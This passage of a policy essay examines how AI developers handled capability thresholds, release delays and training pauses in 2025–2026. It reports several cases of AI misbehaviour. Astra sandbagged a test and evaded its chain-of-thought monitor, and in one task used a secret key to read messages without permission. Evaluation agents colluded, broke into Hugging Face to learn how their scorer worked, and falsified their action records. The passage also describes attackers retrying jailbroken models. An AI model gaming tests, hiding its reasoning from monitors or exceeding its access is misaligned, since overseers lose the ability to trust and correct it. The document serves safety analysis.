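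The best reply is that real-world evidence often arrives late. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform cyberattack and defence within months. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by 22 September software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had still not seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws being found.

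Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The reports measure slightly different things, because total attacks can stay level while more of them involve AI. Still, someone who believed the forecast in June would have had the whole summer to prepare, while someone who waited for the agency to confirm the rise publicly would have acted more than two months after it began.

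One fairly successful forecast does not show that forecasts are reliable in general, and "transform" is a vague word. But the episode weakens the idea that decision-makers can avoid prediction by looking only at existing models. Even deciding to release a thoroughly tested model requires predicting what people will do with it.

### Attacks with cheap and older models

The strongest recent support for putting existing models first comes from cyberattacks. The NCSC's post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) discusses "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that connect an AI model to hacking tools and let it work through an attack step by step. Security companies originally built them to test their clients' defences.

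Attackers combined these programs with cheap open-weight models, or bought access to closed models from illegal resellers. The attacks caused damage ranging from outages to full compromise of the victim's systems, according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly let AI make decisions during attacks. He said many of the models were older and had safeguards that were easy to overcome. If a model refused, the attacker could start a new session and try again.

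In one case, an attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in, without explaining how. After 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a common type of flaw that lets an outsider send commands to a website's database.

The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The programs were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. But they worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

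An automated attacker that is less skilled than a human can still do more damage if it is cheap enough to run against many more targets. Suppose a human attacker tries 20 networks a month and gets into 10% of them, while an automated attacker tries 2,000 and gets into only 1%. The human breaks into 2 networks and the program into 20. An evaluator who measured only the success rate per target would rate the program a tenth as capable as the human, even though it breaks into ten times as many networks.

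In the United States, the FBI warned on 5 December that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants organisations to contain such attacks automatically and to have a person approve payments.

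The FBI's warning focused on ARTEX, an open-source security-testing program released in July. Attackers were misusing it within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub, a website for sharing code, on 8 October, but it kept spreading. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some probably belonged to researchers or legitimate testers.

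This evidence is limited. The FBI did not name victims or say how many incidents there were, and people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. Neither agency showed how many of the break-ins would have happened without AI, which is needed to estimate marginal risk. Noisy attacks are also easier to notice, so investigators may be missing quieter ones that use better models.

Even so, there is good evidence that older models can be useful to criminals, especially when connected to better software. Newer models also tend to use simple methods when those work. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

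The newest models still matter, because organisations that have fixed the familiar problems have more to fear from them than from older ones. On 1 December, a week after its post about familiar weaknesses, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It described the takeover of AISI's hardened network by OpenAI's two latest models as "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Good security practice may be enough against cheap models that look for known flaws, but OpenAI's models took over a network that had no deliberately planted way in.

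### Different tests and different readings

Some of this disagreement is about which tests to run. To find out whether a chatbot encourages delusions, evaluators need the public version, ordinary users and probably several weeks. To measure the most help a model could give a terrorist, they need a version without refusals and the best tools available. Someone concerned with present misuse would also retest old open-weight models whenever a program like ARTEX appears, while someone preparing for future models would rather spend the money on tasks that every existing model fails.

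In other cases, both sides want the same test but disagree about what to do with the results. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted evaluators to keep trying to make models do harmful things, using the most powerful attacks they could build. Like Shevlane and colleagues, they wanted the results to serve as an early warning, but mainly for people who defend networks rather than for developers deciding what to train or release. *AI safety is not a model property* adds that outsiders should lead this work, because a developer has little reason to look hard for a danger that it can't fix.

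The NCSC treated the December result as a warning to defenders and advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and install patches within hours. Someone who worries mainly about future models could support all of this advice and still think OpenAI should be more careful about building its next model.

The two priorities conflict less when abilities spread quickly. If open-weight models stay only months behind the best closed ones, a hacking test on today's newest model also indicates what criminals may soon be able to do with models on their own computers. The priorities overlap much less for sycophancy, which evaluators could miss completely if they looked only for dangerous abilities. For biological weapons, evidence of misuse might not appear until the first attack, so evaluators have to rely mostly on tests and forecasts.

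## What happened when models reached the thresholds?

Between May 2025 and November 2026, test results led Anthropic and OpenAI to change the terms or the date of several releases. The table lists the five main cases.

| Model | Concern | How sure the developer was | What happened to the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Help with biological weapons | Could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold | Went ahead with new filters and security, and no announced delay |
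| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Help with biological weapons | Had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High | Went ahead with new filters and monitoring, and no announced delay |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Hacking | Judged general release too risky | Partners only, until a version with safeguards came out in June |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Hacking | At first could not rule out Critical, then confirmed it | Went ahead 27 days after the first warning, with limits on cybersecurity work |
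| New Claude models (November 2026) | Misuse | Found its filters below the standard it wanted | On hold |

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which it had never used on a model before. Its policy at the time required them for a model that could substantially increase someone's ability to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In Anthropic's own trial, access to Opus 4 had multiplied people's scores for planning to acquire a biological weapon by about 2.5. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also said the model was better than earlier ones at advising novices on such weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

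Anthropic said that it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it did not conclude that the model had done so. It called the protections "precautionary and provisional". They included stronger security against theft of the weights, and filters called constitutional classifiers, which check requests and answers for help with weapons. Anthropic had been preparing for 20 months and announced no delay.

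In October 2026, Amodei said that biologists joked about how strict the filters were and that rival companies sometimes used this to win customers (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He also said that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Outsiders can't easily check how serious those attempts were. If even one was serious, the precaution was probably worthwhile, although Anthropic never proved that Opus 4 needed it.

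Obsolete accused Anthropic of quietly backing away from its commitments, and one change from the same month gives the accusation some support. Shortly before the release of a model that would need the protections in its security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The threshold stayed the same, but the protections it required became easier to provide.

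OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse websites and complete tasks on a virtual computer. In June, OpenAI had described how it was preparing for models that would reach its High threshold for biology. It then treated the agent as having reached that threshold, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It trained the model to refuse more requests and added a two-stage filter, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model decides whether to block the answer.

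This rating may have come late. Critics had already questioned OpenAI's decision to keep its o3 model, released that April, below the threshold.

More than a year later, the High rating for biology is still a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, and Astra reached the mark OpenAI had chosen on three of them. It passed one of the three, a 60-question test with a mark of 80%, only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised the score from 63% to 90%. This is a sensible way to count, because otherwise a company could make a model look less capable by training it to refuse more. OpenAI says that further laboratory trials might change its conclusion.

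### Claude Mythos Preview

In early April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. Only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use it. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over AISI's small simulated company network. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic also began moving staff, including about 150 product engineers, to work on security, reliability and privacy.

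Anthropic ended this restriction in June by releasing Fable, a version with stronger safeguards against hacking. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* explains that Anthropic still considered Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, too risky to release publicly. Amodei has described the delay as four months, which is correct counting from February, when Anthropic first had models of this class. The public waited about two months after the April announcement.

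The decision to release Fable therefore depended heavily on its safeguards. On 10 June someone posted a technique on X that allegedly got around them, and the US government restricted the model. Anthropic examined the technique and said it had produced only "minor, previously known vulnerabilities", according to The Next Web. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that if people could easily bypass the safeguards, Fable might also endanger national security.

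The Next Web also noted that Anthropic released this version four days before it filed to sell shares to the public. A company preparing to sell shares has a strong incentive to release its best product, so the timing is a reason to look closely at the safeguards, though it is not evidence that they were weak.

Amodei wrote that the delay had probably also lost Anthropic a significant part of its lead of several months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete AISI's simulated attack, and in October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Holding Mythos back could therefore give defenders only a few months to find and fix flaws before others had similar tools. Those months may still have been valuable, since the partners with early access were doing that work.

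Anthropic withheld Mythos only weeks after dropping its promise to pause, which shows that a company can accept a costly delay without having promised to. But keeping one product off the market for a few months costs much less than stopping development, so the decision is weak evidence about whether Anthropic would ever stop voluntarily.

### The warning about GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. It published this conclusion the next day, while it was still measuring the model's abilities. It had told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

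Companies normally publish their test results when they release a model, but OpenAI published Astra's almost four weeks before release, which gave outsiders time to ask questions. During that time OpenAI ran more tests, strengthened its safeguards and paused some training. It announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold and released the model on 3 September. OpenAI said that parts of Astra's development and release were delayed by "several weeks" in total.

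### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, the public hacking test, was weaker evidence than it looked, because in one task the model could not exploit the flaw OpenAI had given it and used a different published flaw that it recalled. On OpenAI's newer test, built from 20 recent flaws, Astra still succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

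The most relevant tests used real software. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. They gave it the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (AI agents working under the main one). The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas.

In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to get past the protections that separate a web page from the rest of the computer. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official version that people use. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version. In the operating system, it gave an ordinary user account full control in less than 12 hours.

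Results from outside the company were less clear. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 most realistic challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found serious flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

That seems to conflict with the rating, because OpenAI's definition of Critical requires attacks on hardened systems. Irregular and OpenAI may have used "hardened" differently, but readers can't check because OpenAI withheld the names and settings of the products it tested while some of the flaws might still be unpatched. A model can meet the definition in two ways. One requires attacks on "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described its expert-led tests on only two systems in any detail. The other requires new kinds of attack on hardened targets, but doesn't require many of them.

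OpenAI had a commercial reason to argue that Astra fell just short of Critical, and perhaps could have done so. It rated Astra Critical instead, which makes the rating more credible. AISI's later finding that Astra could take over a hardened test network without human help also supports the rating.

The rating made a practical difference. On 22 September OpenAI released two cheaper models from the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rated both High for hacking and gave them the safeguards it had used for the previous generation.

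### Astra's safeguards

OpenAI had to protect against malicious users and against a model that attacks something without being asked. To guard against malicious users, it first trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. On a fixed set of hacking requests designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

The gap probably exaggerates the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol was likely to do badly because other AI models had written the requests specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI took half of the requests from an attacking model it had not used to train Astra, in case Astra had only learned to resist the attacks it saw in training.

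Even a refusal rate of 91.5% is not much protection by itself against a persistent attacker. If someone tries ten such requests and each has an independent 8.5% chance of success, there is a 59% chance that at least one will succeed (1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59). The test left out OpenAI's other defences, which include filters on the model's answers, stricter refusals for suspicious accounts, and bans. These matter most against someone who keeps trying, because repeated attempts make an account easier to identify.

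OpenAI also hired four private companies to attack the whole set of safeguards, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. OpenAI's own automated search did find new ways to get help with exploits, and the company says it added protections against them. One part of that search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Few attackers could afford that much computing, although a lucky or inventive one might not need it.

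The limits on advanced cybersecurity work depend on who the user is. A small group of testers got access first, and OpenAI planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for verified defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit under the ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on a client's systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

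The public and the trusted defenders therefore use the same model with different safeguards. Someone who took over a trusted account would gain a great deal, so OpenAI requires extra account security for individual members of Daybreak Blue. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that the arrangement also has a downside for defenders who have not joined.

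OpenAI added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause or stop a task, to guard against harmful actions by the model itself. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI also placed a weakly protected server beside very hard hacking problems to test whether Astra would cheat in a similar way. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, attacked the server in just over half of the runs. Astra never attacked it, and solved 1.3% of the problems without cheating.

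### The risks OpenAI accepted

OpenAI admitted in the system card that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. Astra often writes less of this reasoning and has much more control over what it contains. In one test, OpenAI asked it a history question and told it to think about something else. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

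This could affect the dangerous-capability evaluations, because a model could do badly on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning detected fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

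Most of the times Astra hid its behaviour, OpenAI had told it to. In one test, however, it wrote down less of its reasoning after only learning that a monitor was reading it. OpenAI rated Astra below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement largely because its test scores were too low, so those ratings depend on Astra having tried to do well. These findings do not show that it deliberately underperformed on any of the tests behind its ratings.

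OpenAI thought the release was still justified, because Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break rules in the first place. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's staff, the monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of Astra's cases, the user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages without permission.

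Astra often suspects that it is being tested, which weakens the evidence for its better behaviour. Apollo Research, which had access to the model for three days, found that Astra mentioned this suspicion in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it could reason. Apollo therefore thought that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. AISI also reported that Astra sometimes attacked simulated outside targets during difficult hacking tests, even though it often seemed to recognise that they were simulated.

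OpenAI's case for release was therefore partly circular. It accepted weaker monitoring because the model had behaved well in tests, but such tests are less convincing when a model can recognise them and monitors see less of its reasoning. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable. It also said it would not let monitoring decline further beyond a certain limit, which it did not specify, unless it found new ways to show that a model behaves well.

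Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that that summer's slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He added that serious controls to prevent harm still seemed to be missing. The delay to Astra supports his complaint about predictability. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for a Critical model, but outsiders could not have used it to predict whether the delay would last four weeks or a year.

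### Anthropic's hold on new releases

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models". It did so because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the announcement, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one model.

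Anthropic's hold on releases lasts until it has improved its filters. The company separately decided to delay training by at least six weeks, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some coverage mistakenly gave six weeks as the length of the release hold. Customers can still use the existing Claude models, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

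This decision began with a finding that the safeguards were not ready, whereas the earlier ones began with worries about what a model could do. This change is to be expected once models are clearly capable of causing serious harm, because further tests of ability would then add little to the decision. It also means that outsiders need to know how the company tests its filters. Amodei described the standard only as the one "that we believe more capable models require", so they cannot tell when Anthropic has met it.

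The hold is also in tension with Anthropic's argument in February that one company achieves little by pausing while its rivals carry on. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a reason to act alone anyway. He thinks that when one company adopts a responsible practice, job candidates and customers notice, and its rivals come under pressure to copy it. He still considers a complete stop to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. His two positions are compatible if a company can withstand a short delay on its own but not a long one.

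### No permanent stop so far

No company is known to have abandoned a model in these cases because it reached a threshold. Anthropic has kept the version of Mythos 5 without safeguards from the public but released the same model with safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on that summer's pauses and staged releases at both companies and observed that "neither is stopping".

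Two other models came closer to being stopped permanently. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had no plans to release an internal model that it called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It was not clear that a threshold was the reason, and developers can have ordinary reasons for not selling a model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI deactivated an unnamed, unreleased model that had played a key part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was responding to what the model had done, not to a test score.

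A company that sees a worrying result halfway through training can drop the model without outsiders ever learning that it existed, so the public record probably underestimates how often tests stop a model early. But the record does include the models that companies most wanted to sell, and all of those reached the market in some form, except the ones now on hold.

This is mostly by design, since the companies' frameworks let them release a model once they judge its safeguards sufficient. Reaching a threshold would permanently stop a release only if the company could never make the safeguards good enough or decided that doing so would cost more than the model was worth.

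A more severe rating has not reliably meant a longer delay. Astra received OpenAI's most serious rating and came out 27 days after the first public warning, while Anthropic held back its Mythos models for four months. One explanation is that OpenAI had less left to build in August, because it had first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026 and says it strengthened its safeguards with every launch after that. This would support the early evaluators' view that practising on weaker models saves time later. But OpenAI may also have been in more of a hurry or set a lower standard, and the dates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

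### Did companies reinterpret the thresholds?

In the clearest cases, companies treated doubtful models as more dangerous rather than less, which suggests they weren't reading their thresholds narrowly to avoid the consequences. Anthropic applied safeguards to Opus 4 without having shown that it was dangerous, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI also rated Astra Critical, although Irregular's results were open to dispute. The best evidence that companies did read their thresholds narrowly is o3, which OpenAI kept below High in biology despite its high scores.

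The companies have been more willing to change what a threshold requires of them. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it first needed it. In February 2026, the month it first had Mythos-class models, it gave up its promise to pause. The timing may be a coincidence, since Karnofsky explained the change mainly by pointing to security requirements that Anthropic expected to face over the next two years. Either way, the company relaxed the rule as it got closer to the situations the rule was meant for.

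OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the necessary safeguards also had less effect than its wording suggested. In August 2026, OpenAI had neither ruled out nor confirmed a Critical rating, so it could argue that the promise did not yet apply. By the time it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it considered the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI used the weeks in between to strengthen its protections, which was the purpose of the promise, but a company that chooses when to confirm a rating can also choose when its obligations begin.

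Replacing the tests for a threshold could change how capable a model had to be to reach it, even if the threshold's wording stayed the same. In the system card for Astra, OpenAI retired two of its three tests for Critical ability in biology and introduced three new ones. It does not seem to have done this to keep Astra below the threshold, since Astra scored 0% on one retired test, against a mark of 30%, and 11% on the other, against a mark of 90%. OpenAI had also found a flaw in the first of these tests. Some earlier versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test files that each question had exactly one right answer.

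OpenAI set the threshold scores for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them as it learns more. On the one earlier test that OpenAI kept, Astra scored 0.53, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and below the threshold of 0.60. If a later model gets closer to that threshold and OpenAI then raises it, OpenAI will need to give outsiders a good explanation for the change.

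## Is release the right moment to decide?

By the time a company decides whether to release a model, its own staff may have been using it for weeks or months. Some evaluators think the important decisions should come earlier. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR argued that a model could harm the public while it was still inside the company. Someone could steal the weights. An employee could misuse the model, perhaps before anyone outside knew that it existed. Or the model could act against the company's intentions, even during training, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. Testing a product just before it goes on sale makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who use them. It would also make sense for AI if most of the risk came from malicious customers or very wide use.

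Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that if a company uses its best model to do AI research, each model helps to build the next, and abilities could grow quickly without the public noticing. A test at launch would then examine a model that the company had already surpassed. Companies do have stronger models than the ones they sell. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

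METR also pointed out that training is harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from the public or stop its staff using it, but someone can still steal the weights unless the company deletes them. METR still wanted tests before release, but it thought companies should at least also test a model before using it widely themselves, and secure the weights before developing anything more powerful.

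In early 2025 this argument was mostly about what might happen. By 2026 METR was trying to measure the danger. Wiblin (2026) describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining they were an evil version of Claude and working out how to run copies of it there without permission.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence for METR's argument is OpenAI's July 2026 test of hacking ability, which ended in an attack on a real company. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on one task. It used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI called "highly-persistent".

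Each agent was supposed to work alone. But mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible, and the agents with those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They found each other and set up a shared message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not catch the intrusion when it happened.

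These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

The agents had found a way to produce the correct answers within hours, but they assumed that the automated scorer would check how they had got them. They broke into Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how the scorer worked, even though they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on a check of how the answers were produced.

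The models looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained small-scale falsification. This is worrying for anyone who relies on such records to judge a model's behaviour.

Working together made the agents more capable. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and the group reached milestones that no single agent could have reached. An evaluator who tested one agent at a time would have underestimated what the group could do.

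METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove confidential information, although METR says it has noted any omission important to its conclusions. Some of the agents' communication was not in the data, and METR relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the rest. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR has since called for fuller investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace such behaviour back to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

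One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The attack supports METR's claim that a model can do harm without being released, since an unreleased model played a key part. But the damage was far below what OpenAI counts as severe harm, and the attack isn't evidence about theft or misuse by employees.

The incident also complicates METR's advice to test earlier. The agents did the damage during a dangerous-capability evaluation, so testing a model earlier is only safer if the test itself is secure. In a similar case that summer, a model Meta was still developing hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), posted by Rep. Lieu's office.

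### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work to decide whether it could safely resume. In an August account, OpenAI said it now required stronger barriers around any program that a model writes and runs, and more barriers between risky work and the internet. It said it had also removed some shared services that could be vulnerable.

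OpenAI already monitored its internal coding agents and largest training runs, but not every test in which a model could use tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it extended monitoring to all such tests and to all reinforcement learning with tools. Simple detectors now inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

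An AI agent can do a lot in an hour, but an hour would probably have been fast enough in July, because the message board existed for more than two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The bigger problem seems to have been that nobody was watching the right place. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed for the work it covers, though this varies a lot.

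In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and release. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

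### Pauses in training

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have also delayed training itself.

| When (2026) | Company | What it paused or delayed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, for two weeks | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, still on hold on 18 August | To gather more evidence from smaller runs that its models were aligned |
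| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | An agent had escaped from a training environment |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model, for at least six weeks | To improve alignment and the security of the weights |

In August, OpenAI paused part of its AI development over safety for the first time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also just found that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. Because the two warnings came so close together, outsiders can't tell whether either one alone would have led to the pause.

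At the time, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Three months later it announced a longer delay, for a different reason. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models would need better alignment and security than it then had.

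Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and it can use much of what it learns when training resumes. But the delay was also meant to give its security staff time before there were new weights to steal, and they do gain six weeks for that.

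Anthropic also reported in November that it had delayed the full internal deployment of one model and limited its employees' use of it. This comes close to what METR had recommended the year before. Outsiders can check a limit on internal use less easily than a delayed launch, because they can't see who inside a company is using which model.

### Conditions before a large training run

The policies that METR compared already had conditions for halting development. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for documenting the safety of large reinforcement learning runs would add a stricter procedure.

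*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how this would work. The team responsible for the training run explains how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it. Another employee then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, training stops automatically.

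This procedure depends less on accurate forecasts than other ways of deciding before training do. If the containment is strong enough, OpenAI can be wrong about the model's abilities without causing a disaster. OpenAI still needs a rough forecast, because a barrier that would contain one model might fail against a model that is much better at hacking.

OpenAI's guidelines cover more than training. A rule limited to training would not have applied to the July break-in, which happened during an evaluation. The guidelines also call for tamper-proof records of evaluations and internal use, which is sensible given that agents tried to falsify their records.

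OpenAI has not specified how much risk is acceptable or how strong the evidence must be. It calls a full safety case, like those used for aircraft or nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". The people with a veto all work for the company, and the procedure's strictness depends on them. The dissenting report could still help, because it makes one person responsible for finding reasons not to proceed.

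### A waiting period before a model helps to train others

To address the danger that Apollo described, Amodei has proposed requiring companies to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future models. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend considerably. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own.

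A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make research g times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days costs the company roughly

delay = w × (1 − 1/g)

A company that must wait 60 days to use a new model loses more time if the model would speed up its research more. If the model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the company spends 60 days on work that would have taken 40 with the new model, so it loses 20 days. If the model makes research three times as fast, the company loses 40 days.

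The delays also add up over several models. Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. He considers these estimates very uncertain. He supports the idea but would like a longer wait.

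He generously assumes in his estimates that the rule applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", and without a definition of that phrase, a company could improve its models in steps each too small to count. The proposal also needs a rule for what happens during the two-month wait, which is only useful if someone tests the model and has the power to act on a bad result.

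Anthropic's waiting period applies only to research meant to improve later models, so employees could still use the new model for other work from the first day. The wait addresses the speed of AI research but does little about theft of the model or an agent that misbehaves.

### Altman and Brockman's limits

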